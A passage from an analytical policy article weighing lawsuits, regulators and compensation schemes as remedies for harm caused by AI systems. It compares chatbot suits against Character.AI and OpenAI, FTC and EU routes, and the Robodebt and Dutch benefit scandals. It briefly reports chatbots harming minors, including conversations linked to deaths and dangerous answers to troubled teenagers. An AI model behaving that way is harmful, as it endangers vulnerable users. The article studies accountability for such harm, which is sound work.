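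The two Australian settlements average about A$1,360 per person affected, on top of the refunds. That is little for people who spent years fighting a debt collector, but they wouldn't have received it by suing separately. Every Robodebt demand rested on the same faulty calculation, so one legal action could cover hundreds of thousands of them. The Dutch government promised far more to each parent but had to examine applications one by one, and many parents waited years for a decision.

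### How far to rely on liability

| Route | Speed | Reach | Compensation | Changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private chatbot suits** | *Garcia* took 15 months to settle and two years to close | Mostly severe harms | Private settlements; little if the company is insolvent | New limits and controls for minors while cases were pending |
| **State suits against OpenAI** | Began in October 2026 | All consumers in the state | Uncertain; penalties normally go to the state | Courts could order changes to ChatGPT |
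| **FTC** | Inquiry began in summer 2026 | Nationwide | Usually little | Can ban a practice or require deletion of a model |
| **EU product liability** | Untested | Injury, property and data loss | Full compensation from a solvent company | Unknown |
| **Class actions and public schemes after benefit scandals** | Years to end the practice, then years to pay | Tens or hundreds of thousands | Secure, but often small or late | Governments ended both practices |

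The best argument for liability is that a family can sue without waiting for an official to act. Lawsuits may also change products long before plaintiffs receive any money. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a year after Garcia's suit and before any trial. The lawsuits weren't the only pressure, since the FTC had begun asking both companies about chatbots and children in September 2025, but they very likely had some effect. The European investigations of Grok have taken almost a year without a decision.

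Liability favours people with large losses. Many American injury lawyers take about a third of what they win and nothing if they lose. If a case costs $300,000 to bring and has a 30% chance of success, a win must bring in at least $3 million for the lawyer to break even on average. A court might award that much for a death, but it wouldn't for a rejected job application. Smaller claims need a class action, which works best when everyone suffered from the same mistake. Applicants rejected by the same hiring tool might qualify, but people harmed by a chatbot may have had very different conversations with it.

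The Pro-Human AI Declaration's demand that developers pay for harm would help more if it came with compulsory insurance or a compensation fund. Otherwise a company could be fully liable but unable to pay. Insurers can't easily price risks this new, but they could start with limited cover for injuries to minors. Regulators or public compensation schemes are the better choice for small, identical losses.

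A few results would change this assessment. If American appeals courts hold that a chatbot's design is a product, families across the country will have a workable claim. If they decide that nearly everything a chatbot does is protected speech, most of these cases will fail, and people who say existing law is enough will lose one of their main examples. Jury verdicts would also matter, because nobody yet knows how often plaintiffs can persuade a jury that a chatbot caused a death.

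The final payments from Character.AI's bankruptcy will show how much people with valid claims against a failed AI company can recover. In Europe, governments could publish how many people bring software claims under the new directive, how many get the evidence they request, and how many are paid. If 100 people sue and 60 recover most of their losses within two years, the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive will look less serious, at least for injuries. If only five do, claimants will need stronger legal presumptions in their favor or a public compensation fund.

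Researchers could also test whether lawsuits make chatbots safer. Every few months, they could pose as troubled teenagers in the same simulated conversations with each company's chatbot, then compare companies that lost or settled cases with those that nobody had sued. Companies that haven't been sued may also improve because they fear being next, so a small difference wouldn't prove that lawsuits had failed to make chatbots safer. But if dangerous answers were as common after several large verdicts as before, it would be hard to argue that paying victims was enough to prevent further harm.
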